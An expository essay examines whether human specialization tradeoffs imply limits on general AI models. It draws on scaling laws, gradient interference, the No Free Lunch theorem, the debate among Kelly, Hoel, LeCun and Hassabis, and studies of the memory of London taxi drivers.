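# Do Human Specialization Tradeoffs Predict Limits on Generality in Trained Models?

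## What a specialization tradeoff is and how one shows

People who become very good at one thing usually give up something else. Some writers infer that an AI system built to be good at everything must be worse at each task than a system built only for that task. Whether they are right depends on why people face this tradeoff and whether the same reasons apply to trained models.

A specialization tradeoff is a gain in one ability that causes a loss in another, for the same learner with the same resources. A surgeon's bad cooking is evidence of a tradeoff only if the years of surgery kept the cooking bad. Someone who improves at both after an extra year of practice may still face a tradeoff, because the extra year added resources. Generality means competence across many different kinds of task. It comes in degrees and does not require the ability to solve every conceivable problem. The *International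 AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, similarly uses "general-purpose AI" to mean models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specific function.

### The vocabulary of trained models

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Training sets a network's parameters, which are numbers that determine how strongly one node affects another. Researchers therefore also call them weights.

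A token is the unit of text a language model processes, roughly three quarters of an English word. Given a run of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is 1 bit if the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, 2 bits if it gave one quarter, and zero if it gave a probability of one. According to *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026), an optimization algorithm adjusts the parameters during training so that the true next token gets as high a probability as possible. The algorithm uses the gradient, a list of slopes that show how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, and repeatedly takes small steps down the slope.

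Developers train models in two phases. The first, pretraining, is long and uses broad text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that a typical run uses hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, code repositories, web pages and archives. The second, post-training, shapes the model's skills and behaviour, and may use example answers, or rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. A developer who trains a general model further on, say, radiological images is making a specialist.

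### Time, capacity and interference

Three different things could explain why a learner gets better at skill A but gets worse at skill B or never becomes good at it.

The learner may have run out of time. A person has limited hours and a model has limited training tokens, or limited computation to process them, and whatever goes to A does not go to B. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a full breakdown of the tokens used to pretrain a recent model. The developers used about 12 trillion: 10 trillion from a broad mixture, 1 trillion from a more strictly filtered part of the same material, and 0.9 trillion to extend the length of text the model can handle, with reasoning and agent data added. Including another trillion tokens of medical text in the same total would have meant a trillion fewer of something else. More training on A does not always cause an equal loss at B, because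 practice at A sometimes improves B as well. Researchers call this positive transfer, and they call it negative transfer when training on A makes B worse.

A learner may also lack the capacity for both skills. Capacity is how much a learner can store or represent at once, and in a model it grows with the number of parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured it in *How much do language models memorize?* by training language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict a string only by storing it. The amount stored rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues point to a real model of that size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes, which is about two thousand times what it could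 store. When they trained their models on real text instead of random strings, the models memorized until they reached capacity and then began to learn reusable patterns instead.

A capacity limit therefore hurts more when a learner must store many separate facts, which compete for room, than when it learns a general method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on factual questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size. Developers have, however, kept fitting more reasoning and instruction-following ability into fewer parameters. The two differ because reasoning can't supply an arbitrary fact. For example, someone who knows roughly when universities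 tend to be founded can narrow one founding year to perhaps 500 candidates, but picking the right one still takes about 9 more bits of information.

Overlap between tasks also stretches capacity. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, studied a network in which several tasks share one internal representation of the input, and proved that

sum over tasks of I(Z; Y) ≤ C + TC.

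Here I(Z; Y) is the number of bits that the shared representation Z carries about the right answer Y to one task, C is the most information about the input that Z can carry, and TC, the total correlation, measures how much the answers to the different tasks overlap. C is capacity for handling an input, not the long-term storage that Morris and colleagues measured. Suppose there are ten tasks that need 5 bits each. If their answers are independent, TC is zero and C must be at least 50. If C is only 20, Z can carry at most 2 bits per task on average, and every missing bit adds at least a bit to that task's loss. If the answers overlap by 30 bits, the minimum for C drops to 20. This is only a minimum, so a network with 20 bits might still do badly.

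More training cures a shortage of time and does nothing for a shortage of capacity. A formula that researchers fit to language models makes the difference visible:

loss = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, L₀ the error that no model can remove, and A and B are constants. In one widely used fit, α is about 0.46 and β about 0.51. Doubling the training text then cuts the last term by about 30 per cent, and doubling the parameters cuts the middle term by about 27 per cent. With unlimited text, the last term vanishes but the middle one doesn't change. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, take this as a sign that a small model will never learn some of what a large model learns, however long the small one trains. They use the formula to motivate this claim, not to prove it, since such curves need not hold in the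 limit.

They then asked which part the small model misses. In a simplified network, they showed that each feature of a task has a utility equal to how often the task comes up times how much the feature helps, and that a network with room for N features keeps the N most useful. Suppose one task makes up 95 per cent of the data and another 5 per cent, and that in both the first feature is worth 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with four slots therefore uses all four for the common task, and a fifth slot would go to the rare task's best feature.

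### Interference, worked by hand

Interference occurs when learning or doing one task worsens performance on another because both use the same mechanisms. It can happen even when the system has enough capacity for both.

A model with a single weight w can show a tradeoff between two tasks. The loss on task one is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and the loss on task two is (w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. The sum of the losses is 2w² + 2, which is smallest at w = 0, where each task has a loss of 1, though either could reach 0 alone. The gradient there is 2(0 − 1) = −2 for task one and 2(0 + 1) = +2 for task two. Training on task one would therefore raise w and training on task two would lower it by the same amount, so training on both leaves w at 0.

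If the model also gets a signal for which task it is facing, and a second weight v that is active only on task two, the loss on task one is still (w − 1)², but the loss on task two becomes (w + v + 1)². Setting w = 1 and v = −2 brings both losses to zero. The two tasks' gradients on w still conflict at the first step, but v can change. As v falls toward −1, task two's gradient on w shrinks to zero, and task one can then raise w while v decreases further to compensate.

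The signal is as necessary as the extra weight. Without it, v would be on for both tasks, the model would in effect have a single weight, w + v, and the best compromise would again give a loss of 1 on each task. When the same input has two different correct answers and nothing indicates which one applies, adding capacity doesn't help.

With one weight, the tradeoff was a capacity problem, since no value of w suits both tasks. The two-weight model can show interference without a capacity limit. In this example, the model starts at w = 1 and v = 0, which solves task one, and then trains only on task two. Both weights receive the same gradient, so they fall together until w + v = −1, at w = 0 and v = −1. Task two's loss is now 0, but task one's loss has risen from 0 back to 1, even though some setting of the two weights solves both tasks. Researchers call it forgetting when later training destroys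 an ability the model had before.

| Training | w | v | Loss on task one | Loss on task two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, both tasks together | 0 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Two weights, both tasks together | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two weights, task one and then only task two | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The same reasoning works with billions of weights. *Recon* (2023) shows that a small step of size α along task i's downhill direction changes task j's loss by about −α times the product of the two gradients (the dot product, when there are many weights). In the one-weight example, a step of 0.1 for task one should change task two's loss by −0.1 × (−2 × 2) = +0.4. The exact change is 0.44, because w moves to 0.2 and the loss rises from 1 to (0.2 + 1)² = 1.44. When the product is negative, the gradients conflict, so a small step that helps one task hurts the other. Researchers usually report the cosine similarity,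 which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) popularized the idea along with a fix that deletes the part of each task's gradient that opposes the other's. The fix sped up learning in the paper's experiments. In the one-weight example, it would delete both gradients and leave w at 0, so it can remove a gradient conflict without removing the tradeoff.

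### Whether size relieves interference

Huang and colleagues tested this in language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on ordinary text mixed with an invented task, comparing pairs of arbitrary tokens, that appeared at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the task when it was rare. With the total number of examples held constant, models did worse when the examples arrived in clumps up to 100 batches apart. Small models learned a little of the task from each clump, but updates from ordinary text erased it before the next one.

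The gradients fit that account. In the model with 20 million parameters, ordinary text produced gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.10, give or take 0.09, to the direction the rare task needed. The positive average does not show that ordinary text helped, because the similarity varied widely from batch to batch, as it would if the collisions were random. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the similarity was 0.00008, give or take 0.02, so ordinary text barely affected those neurons. Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or much longer training, and they call their results supporting evidence.

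A geometric argument supports the same conclusion. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) start from the observation that language models represent far more features than they have dimensions, so the features must overlap. When many directions share a space of m dimensions, the squared overlap between them is about 1/m at best. For 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that is roughly 0.001, and quadrupling the width cuts it to about a quarter. The interference from this overlap never reaches zero, but it falls steadily as the model widens.

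Larger pretraining runs also show little direct conflict between gradients. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tracked the gradients of a 1-billion-parameter model as it trained on six languages, and the cosine similarity between languages seldom fell below −0.1. For a somewhat smaller model trained on six kinds of English text, the similarity was mostly positive, though it declined during training. Gradient conflict is an imperfect gauge, however. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of tasks throughout training and found that the count did not track how well the models performed.

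Some results go against the trend. *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) took a pair of tasks with strong negative transfer and widened the network's hidden layer in steps from 32 neurons to 2,048. The harm persisted at every width, which the paper attributes to differences in the data. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) studied post-training by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and found worse negative interference in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1.5 billion. Given many attempts per problem, the larger model could even end up solving fewer.

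Extra capacity can also reduce transfer between tasks. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proves, for simple linear tasks, that once the shared part of a network is as wide as the number of tasks, no task helps any other. A task with little data then loses the help it could have gotten from the others. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) found less interference and more positive transfer in larger networks, though the gains shrank as the networks grew. The evidence that size reduces interference is strongest for pretraining on mixed text and weaker for post-training. Larger networks may not reduce conflicts that come from the data themselves at all.

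### Why comparing individuals can hide a tradeoff

The obvious way to look for a tradeoff is to measure two skills in many people and see whether those who are high on one are low on the other. Biologists tried this approach for decades with traits such as lifespan and number of offspring, where theory strongly predicts a tradeoff. According to *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) found that such studies often show little or no evidence of one. Another meta-analysis, on genetic correlations, found that survival and other life-history traits tended to increase together.

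The Dutch biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong had offered an explanation in 1986. Individuals differ in how they divide their resources, and they also differ in how much they have to divide. Let an individual have resources R, and let it put a share a into skill one and the remaining 1 − a into skill two. The skills are then aR and (1 − a)R. Inside any one individual the tradeoff is strict, because a unit moved to skill one is a unit taken from skill two. Across individuals, if a and R vary independently and μ is the mean of a, the covariance of the two skills is

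μ(1 − μ)Var(R) − Var(a)E[R²].

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The left-hand term comes from some individuals having more to divide between the two skills than others, which tends to make the skills rise together. The right-hand term comes from individuals dividing what they have differently, which tends to make one skill fall as the other rises. The covariance is positive if the left-hand term is larger and negative if the right-hand term is larger.

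Suppose the average individual splits evenly, so that μ = 0.5, and that a has a standard deviation of 0.1 and R has a mean of 100. If the standard deviation of R is 40, then Var(R) is 1,600, E[R²] is 11,600, and the covariance is 400 − 116 = 284. The correlation is about +0.55, and a researcher who plotted the two skills would see some individuals who are good at both, others who are poor at both, and no tradeoff. If the standard deviation of R is 10, the covariance is 25 − 101 = −76 and the correlation is about −0.60, even though individuals make the same choices in both populations. The correlation changes sign when the standard deviation of R is about 20, a fifth of the mean, which is not a large spread for something like years of schooling or money for lessons. That spread would be tiny among AI models, since the largest model that Li tested had about 12,000 times as many parameters as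 the smallest.

A female burying beetle raises her young on the carcass of a small animal, which is all the food the family gets, so experimenters can control R by choosing the carcass. *Effects of variation in resource acquisition* compared females given small carcasses with females given large ones of 23 to 28 grams. On small carcasses, females with more young had smaller young. On large ones the relationship disappeared, and families often left some of the meat uneaten. An earlier experiment, with large carcasses of only 15 to 20 grams, had found a weaker but still negative relationship. Van Noordwijk and de Jong's model explains how variation in resources can mask a tradeoff that every individual still faces. Enough resources can also remove the tradeoff, which the model doesn't cover, because the young have no reason to compete when there is more food than they can eat.

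### Two questions for each case

Skills can therefore be positively correlated despite a tradeoff, and a negative correlation does not establish what caused it. Better evidence comes from holding resources fixed while changing how a learner divides them, or from following one learner as it acquires a new skill. The questions for each case, human or machine, are what causes the tradeoff and whether it shrinks as the learner gets more time or capacity.

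How a tradeoff responds to more training or a larger model helps show its cause. If it shrinks with more practice or more tokens at the same size, that suggests training time was the limit. If it stops shrinking however long training lasts, but shrinks in a larger model, the smaller model lacked capacity. If it depends on the order of training or on how the tasks are mixed, interference is the more likely cause, and a larger model may or may not help. Researchers can test only some of this in people, because they can't double a person's lifespan or brain size. Developers can train a model for longer and make it larger, and a tradeoff that persists through both is the kind that would still limit a general model however large it became.

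## The argument from human limits to machine limits

The claim that a general machine must lose to specialized ones predates language models and began as a question about cost. In May 1997, days after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) posted *Is Software Generality Overrated?* to an internet mailing list. A narrow system had again achieved a milestone that people had expected general AI to reach. Hanson did not doubt that software would eventually match the breadth of human skills, but he wondered how long the costs of generality would delay this.

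General software runs more slowly than specialized software and takes longer to write, test and maintain. It also needs the common sense that people pick up as they grow up, which programmers would have to write down. The benefits might be modest, because many people already have broad abilities that their narrow jobs don't use. Hanson thought that if people kept the general reasoning and computers took the routine tasks, the boundary between them might move slowly. People might even learn to speed up their own brains before computers took over the general reasoning.

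Much of this cost came from the way people made software in 1997. Developers no longer write common sense down by hand, because a network can learn it from text, and one training run serves many uses. A large general model is still slower on a simple question than a small model built for that question, because it needs more computation. That may be a good reason for a business to buy the small model, but the extra computation is no reason to expect worse answers from the large one.

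### Kelly and Hoel on performance

Twenty years later, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (published in Wired in 2017 and on his blog, The Technium) that intelligence consists of many separate abilities. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but it is much weaker than a person at other things. Kelly described human intelligence as one more specific type, which evolved to keep a single species alive. He thought neither evolution nor engineers could escape tradeoffs: "You cannot optimize every dimension." Someone might build a mind like a Swiss army knife, which does many things passably, but specialized agents would outperform it at each of them. He compared this to physical machines, which as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, though no single machine beats an average person at everything.

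The precedent is weaker for software. A crane's shape stops it from doing a lathe's work, but one computer can run both a chess program and a spreadsheet. Kelly's conclusion about superhuman AI also doesn't follow from his premise alone. If a general system came second to a different specialist system at each of a hundred tasks, Kelly would be right that specialists beat it, but it could still outperform every human at all of them.

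The neuroscientist Erik Hoel took the idea further in July 2017 with *Superintelligence is a free lunch*. He compared a superintelligence to a "superorganism" that would be fitter in every environment than the organisms living there: hardier than a tardigrade, quicker to multiply than bacteria, a better hunter than a pack of orcas. Biologists can define such a creature, but evolution can't produce it, because a mutation that helps in one environment will often, perhaps always, hurt in another. Hoel thought that adapting a brain or a neural network to one problem likewise handicaps it at others. He called this the No Free Lunch principle, after a theorem from the 1990s. As evidence he cited researchers' difficulty getting a network trained on one task to do well on another, and a study of simple game-playing AIs in which no program did well across all the games.

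The original version of Hoel's essay also drew on human psychology. The blogger Kaura, in a reply titled *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* (2017), reports that Hoel pointed to savants, who excel at one mental skill and have serious difficulties with others. Hoel also likened mental abilities to sliders, most of them coupled so that raising one lowers another. For example, more attention might mean less memory.

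Hoel has since added a note to the essay conceding that individual AI agents now do very well across multiple tasks without switching between separate modules. He expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. The concession undercuts his evidence from networks and games but not his analogy with evolution. A reader who commented under the essay objected to that analogy, arguing that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, so some improvements are not tradeoffs. A tradeoff becomes unavoidable only for a system that already does as well as its resources allow. Below that limit, a system can improve at many things at once, and the reader argued that humans may be far below it.

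### The premises of Goldfeder and colleagues

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give the most developed version of this argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want researchers to give up artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is one of the four coauthors. Their case has several premises, each of which can be right or wrong independently of the others.

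One argument starts from the fact that energy is finite. A system that spends its energy on a limited set of tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the amount per task then approaches zero. This holds if every task needs its own energy. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of training and 100 tasks. With no overlap, each task gets 10 units, while a specialist's single task gets 1,000. Now suppose 600 of the specialist's units go to things all 100 tasks need, such as reading text. A general learner can spend 600 units on those and 4 on each task's own needs, so every task benefits from 604. Giving every task the full 1,000 would take 40,600 units instead of 100,000. With equal training, the specialist still does better on its task, by a margin that depends on the overlap and on how much its last 396 units add.

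Goldfeder and colleagues take their next premise from ecology. Organisms that can live in many environments have traits suited to each but never the ideal combination for any one, so natural selection tends to favour a close fit to local conditions. They expect customers to select AI models in the same way, neglecting those that are too costly or not accurate enough in the domains that matter. The analogy leaves out that a general model can spread its training cost over far more customers than a specialised one can.

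Negative transfer, in which training on one task hurts performance on another, does happen in neural networks, as the argument assumes. But Huang and colleagues found less of it in larger models during pretraining, so it supports a permanent limit only where making the network larger doesn't remove the conflict between tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from the difficulty of planning. In the worst case, the computation needed to solve a planning problem grows so fast with the problem's size that no computer could finish it. An agent that handles only certain environments, goals and actions can exploit their regularities and avoid the worst cases. This is a reason to doubt that one planner could handle every conceivable environment, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an agent could handle many environments by exploiting the regularities of each.

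The argument's main example of specialization is AlphaFold, a system Google DeepMind designed and trained solely to predict protein structures. AlphaFold is good evidence that focusing on one task works, but a comparison with a general model that had the same resources is needed to tell whether breadth would have hurt performance.

Finally, some large models route each query to a subset of their parameters, which Goldfeder and colleagues take as an acknowledgment that uniform sharing has limits. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to fall short of a protein specialist unless it recovers specialization internally. That exception weakens their argument considerably, because it allows a single model to contain many specialists and pick the right one, which would give its users a general system. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online post about whether generalists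 might be far worse than specialists, includes the same reply, that an engineer could make a good generalist by networking specialists together.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, the observation that methods that use more computation tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they still expect the system to gain from working on proteins alone. Experiments can test this second expectation more directly than any other part of their case.

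### The No Free Lunch theorem

Hoel and Goldfeder and colleagues all invoke the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996. Take m items, each of which has one of two labels. A problem is one way of labelling all the items, so there are 2^m problems. A learner sees the labels of some items and predicts the labels of the others. For every learner A,

(1/2^m) × (sum over all problems f of accuracy(A, f)) = 1/2,

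where accuracy is the share of unseen items that A labels correctly. In words, if every possible problem counts equally, every learner averages exactly 50 per cent on what it has not seen. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for search and optimization in 1997: an algorithm that does better on one class of problems does correspondingly worse on the rest.

An example with three mushrooms is enough to check this. A learner finds out that two of them are safe to eat and has to predict whether the third is. Only two problems fit what it has seen, one where the third mushroom is safe and one where it is poisonous.

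| Learner | Accuracy if the third is safe | Accuracy if the third is poisonous | Average if both are equally likely | Average if safe is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts that the pattern continues | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Predicts that the pattern breaks | 0% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The same thing happens whatever the first two labels are, so the average over all eight problems is also 50 per cent. In the last column, the problems are not weighted equally, and the learners' averages differ.

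Equal weights amount to a world without patterns, where two safe mushrooms give no information about a third. In such a world, even a learner with unlimited energy would score 50 per cent. A specialist would score the same, so the theorem gives specialists no advantage. Goldfeder and colleagues present their point about finite energy as another way to frame the theorem, but it is a separate argument that needs its own support.

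Another version doesn't need equal weights. For every learner, there is some problem on which it does badly while another learner gets everything right. So no learner can be best at everything, but the problem on which a given learner does badly may never come up.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured how much real data differ from the data the theorem averages over. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. At most 1 in 512 strings of random bits can be shortened by 10 bits or more, so nearly all the data in the theorem's average can't be compressed much. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several tabular and image datasets, most of the sets of labels took up far less space than random labels would.

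Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a design made for one domain works in another. They took tables of data on subjects such as clicks and airline delays, rearranged each row as an image, and gave the images to a type of network designed for photographs. The network predicted the labels well, although neighbouring cells in a table have no spatial relation. They also found that GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that came from simpler formulas, and that even untrained language models tended to produce simple sequences. They conclude that real problems and neural networks share a bias toward simplicity, which would explain why one kind of network can learn so many of them. In their view, the theorems do not directly matter for building real models.

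LeCun nevertheless used the theorem again in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), to argue that no learning system can learn more than a small number of tasks efficiently. The number is small as a share of all possible tasks, nearly all of which are patternless. François Chollet, another AI researcher, had appealed to the theorem in a similar way in 2017. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the human brain works better than other primates' brains in an extremely broad set of environments, including some that natural selection never prepared it for, such as the Moon, where people can function because the past is still a guide to the future.

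Every learner still needs assumptions that suit its problems. Goldfeder and colleagues also make this point, and they infer that narrower assumptions will do better. Goldblum and colleagues did not refute that inference, because a learner that does well on many tasks may still lose to the best specialist on each. But they found that choosing the right specialist can be automated. If someone tested 100 million candidate models on 20,000 examples and picked the best, there would be a more than 99 per cent probability that its accuracy on new examples was within 3.4 percentage points of its test score. In one experiment, a small image network did better on small datasets and a large one did better on a big dataset. A weighted mixture of the two, with a penalty for relying on the large one, did well on both kinds of dataset.

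### Where human limits come from

In a reply to Kelly and Hoel, Kaura agrees that no system can solve every problem and that tradeoffs will eventually limit machines too, but argues that human limits are poor evidence of where that will happen, because many of them come from biology. A larger brain would use more energy and give off more heat, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Smaller, more densely packed neurons would help with complex information, but human neurons are already close to the size at which random misfiring becomes a problem. Signals also take time to travel along nerve fibres, so the longer distances in a larger brain slow it down.

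Natural selection also favored reasoning only where it helped reproduction. In an intensely social species, being likeable can help more than being right, and Kaura attributes many human biases to this. An engineer building a machine to reason need not design for reproduction or likeability. On this account, human brains devote much of their capacity to biological and social work that an artificial system could give up in exchange for more useful skills.

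Human and machine limits differ partly in degree. Like brains, data centres use energy and give off heat, and signals take time to reach their chips. But a developer can buy more power and chips.

Kaura's other argument is that the tradeoffs in Hoel's sliders may not be logically necessary. Mental abilities correlate positively among most people, and some savants function well with no notable loss elsewhere, which would be hard to explain if the abilities had to work against each other. The savants are the better evidence, since a positive correlation across people can hide a tradeoff, as in van Noordwijk and de Jong's model. Kaura also suggests that a machine could make some tradeoffs temporary by switching between ways of thinking as each task required. People can do this only to a limited extent. Someone whose good memory interferes with creativity, for example, can't temporarily weaken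 that memory.

### Two uses of the word "general"

Late in 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and in December Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect" on X. According to The Decoder's news report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun argued that people seem general only to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves.

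Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree around the data it learns from. He used "general" to mean that a system could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He considered brains and large AI models approximately general in this sense. He also thought it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

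Goldfeder and colleagues replied that they had not confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and they read Hassabis's general intelligence as the ability to adapt to any computable task. They think humans have neither. They doubt that the brain is roughly equivalent to a universal computer, but argue that even if it is, its finite memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people don't notice this limit because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

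Both sides' arguments have a gap. Counting possible problems weights them all equally, as the No Free Lunch theorem does. Most ways to assign a yes or no answer to each combination of 50 yes-or-no facts have no pattern, so a learner could only store one as a table of 2^50 bits, about 140 terabytes. No brain could hold that table, but the table would also be useless. Hassabis assumes enough time and memory, which are the limits in dispute. A learner that could eventually master everything may still have to choose what to learn when its time and memory are limited. LeCun's chess example shows the effect of too little memory, so it is weak evidence about whether breadth reduces performance.

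On some matters the two men agree more than their words suggest. LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans "in all domains", and that his objection is to the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues propose the goal of superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to learn useful tasks that humans can't. If generality comes in degrees, such a system would be extremely general. Kelly disagrees with both men about the facts, since he expects that no single entity will ever do everything better than people.

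LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about facts. LeCun doubts that language models can lead to human-level AI, while Hassabis said in 2026 that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best results from separate specialists, with engineers designing how they work together, whereas Hassabis thinks one architecture can learn everything.

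### Predictions that evidence can test

If focus itself is valuable, a specialist should beat a general model with the same training budget and number of parameters. That would surprise few people at small sizes, but a permanent limit also requires the gap to persist as both models grow. A general model that wins because it had a hundred times the computation would not refute the claim about equal resources, though it would undermine the advice to build specialists.

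Hoel's sliders imply that people who develop an extreme skill should lose some other ability, even when they have time to spare. If time is the only limit, more practice should make up for the loss. Interference between two tasks should persist even in someone who has practised both, unless practice can separate them.

Adding tasks or languages to a network of fixed size should make it worse at those it already handles. Kaura's view suggests that this loss can shrink as the network grows, while Hoel's principle suggests that it will reappear in some other ability. If specialization helps by keeping tasks separate, models with internal routing should outperform uniform models that use the same amount of computation, and specialists merged into one set of parameters should each lose some skill. Among people or models with equal resources, high scores on one kind of test should go with low scores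 on another.

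## London taxi drivers: a skill with a measured cost

Researchers have tested London's licensed taxi drivers unusually carefully for the kind of loss that Hoel's sliders predict. The drivers learn their skill as adults, pass official exams in it and score about average on intelligence tests, so their expertise does not just reflect exceptional general ability.

### What the drivers learn

Drivers must learn what they call "the Knowledge", which covers about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station and thousands of landmarks. They must be able to plan a route between any two places from memory. Learning this usually takes three to four years of unpaid study. *London taxi drivers* (Griesbauer, Manley and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Trainees begin with 320 set routes, mostly two to three miles long, which they trace on maps and travel repeatedly, often on a scooter.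 They also explore the area within a quarter of a mile of each end of every route, and gradually learn to link the routes into one network.

Trainees take a practice test and a multiple-choice paper, then a series of oral examinations called "appearances". The examiner names two places, and the trainee recites every street and turn on the shortest legal route, losing points for hesitation. The interval between appearances falls from 56 days to 28 and then 21, and trainees who do badly too often must repeat a stage. Typically 50 to 60 per cent of trainees never qualify.

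### Drivers compared with other people

Eleanor Maguire's group at University College London published scans of these drivers' brains in 2000. The researchers studied the hippocampus, a structure on each side of the brain that people use to form new memories and find their way. Compared with other men of similar age, the drivers had more grey matter (the tissue containing most nerve cell bodies) at the back of the hippocampus and less at the front. The difference was larger in men who had driven a taxi for longer.

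Maguire, Woollett and Spiers (2006), in *London taxi drivers and bus drivers*, then compared taxi drivers with bus drivers, who face the same traffic but follow fixed routes. The brain difference remained, so driving and its stresses could not explain it. The taxi drivers were also worse at learning new visual and spatial information, which was the first hint of a disadvantage.

Woollett and Maguire (2009), in *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, followed this up by giving about five hours of tests to each of 20 taxi drivers, who had been driving for 12 years on average, and 20 men of similar age, schooling and IQ. The drivers knew London better, as expected. When asked which of two landmarks was closer to a third, they were right 8.9 times out of 10, against 7.7 for the controls. The groups did about equally well on attention, working memory, perception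 and reasoning, and on memory for faces, single words, stories and public events.

The drivers did worse than the controls at learning certain new associations. In one test, people studied 16 photographs of objects on a board and then had to put each one back in its place. The drivers needed 4 rounds on average to place them all correctly, and the controls needed 2.95. Half an hour later, the drivers placed 9.4 objects correctly and the controls 10.9. In another test, people copied a complicated line drawing and drew it again from memory after half an hour. The drivers scored 19.7 out of 36 and the controls 24.9. Both gaps in recall after half an hour are about one standard deviation, so the average driver scored below roughly five in six of the controls. The drivers also remembered fewer word pairs.

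The word-pair result did not replicate when Woollett tested 20 more drivers and 18 more controls for a doctoral thesis, *Plasticity in the Human Hippocampus* (2010). The drivers again took longer to learn where objects belonged (2.95 rounds against 2.11) and remembered fewer positions, but they matched the controls on the same word-pair test and at linking pictures with pictures, names with faces and sounds with objects. Woollett concluded that the drivers were worse only at remembering where things are. The evidence on words is less clear, because on a new test with abstract words the drivers recalled 4.2 of 8 pairs after a delay and the controls 5.55. Woollett reports no significant difference, but relative to the spread of scores this gap is about as large as the one for objects.

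### Following trainees from start to finish

Comparing drivers with other people can't show what the training did, since the drivers may have been different before they started. Comparing each person's scores before and after training removes that problem, and testing a control group at the same two times shows how much scores change without training. Such a study is still not a randomized experiment, since people choose whether to train and whether to give up.

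In *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) scanned and tested 79 trainees and 31 controls at the start of the trainees' training. Three to four years later, they retested the controls, 39 trainees who had qualified, and 20 who had failed or given up. The groups did not differ significantly in brain structure, background or memory at the start. By the second session, grey matter had increased at the back of the hippocampus in all 39 who qualified, but had not changed significantly in the controls or the trainees who did not qualify. Those who did not qualify had trained for nearly as many months, but for about 17 hours a week instead of 35.

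This is good evidence that learning the Knowledge changes the brain, although the growth was too small to show up in a comparison of the groups' final scans. The front of the hippocampus did not shrink. Woollett and Maguire suggest that it shrinks later, after the back has grown.

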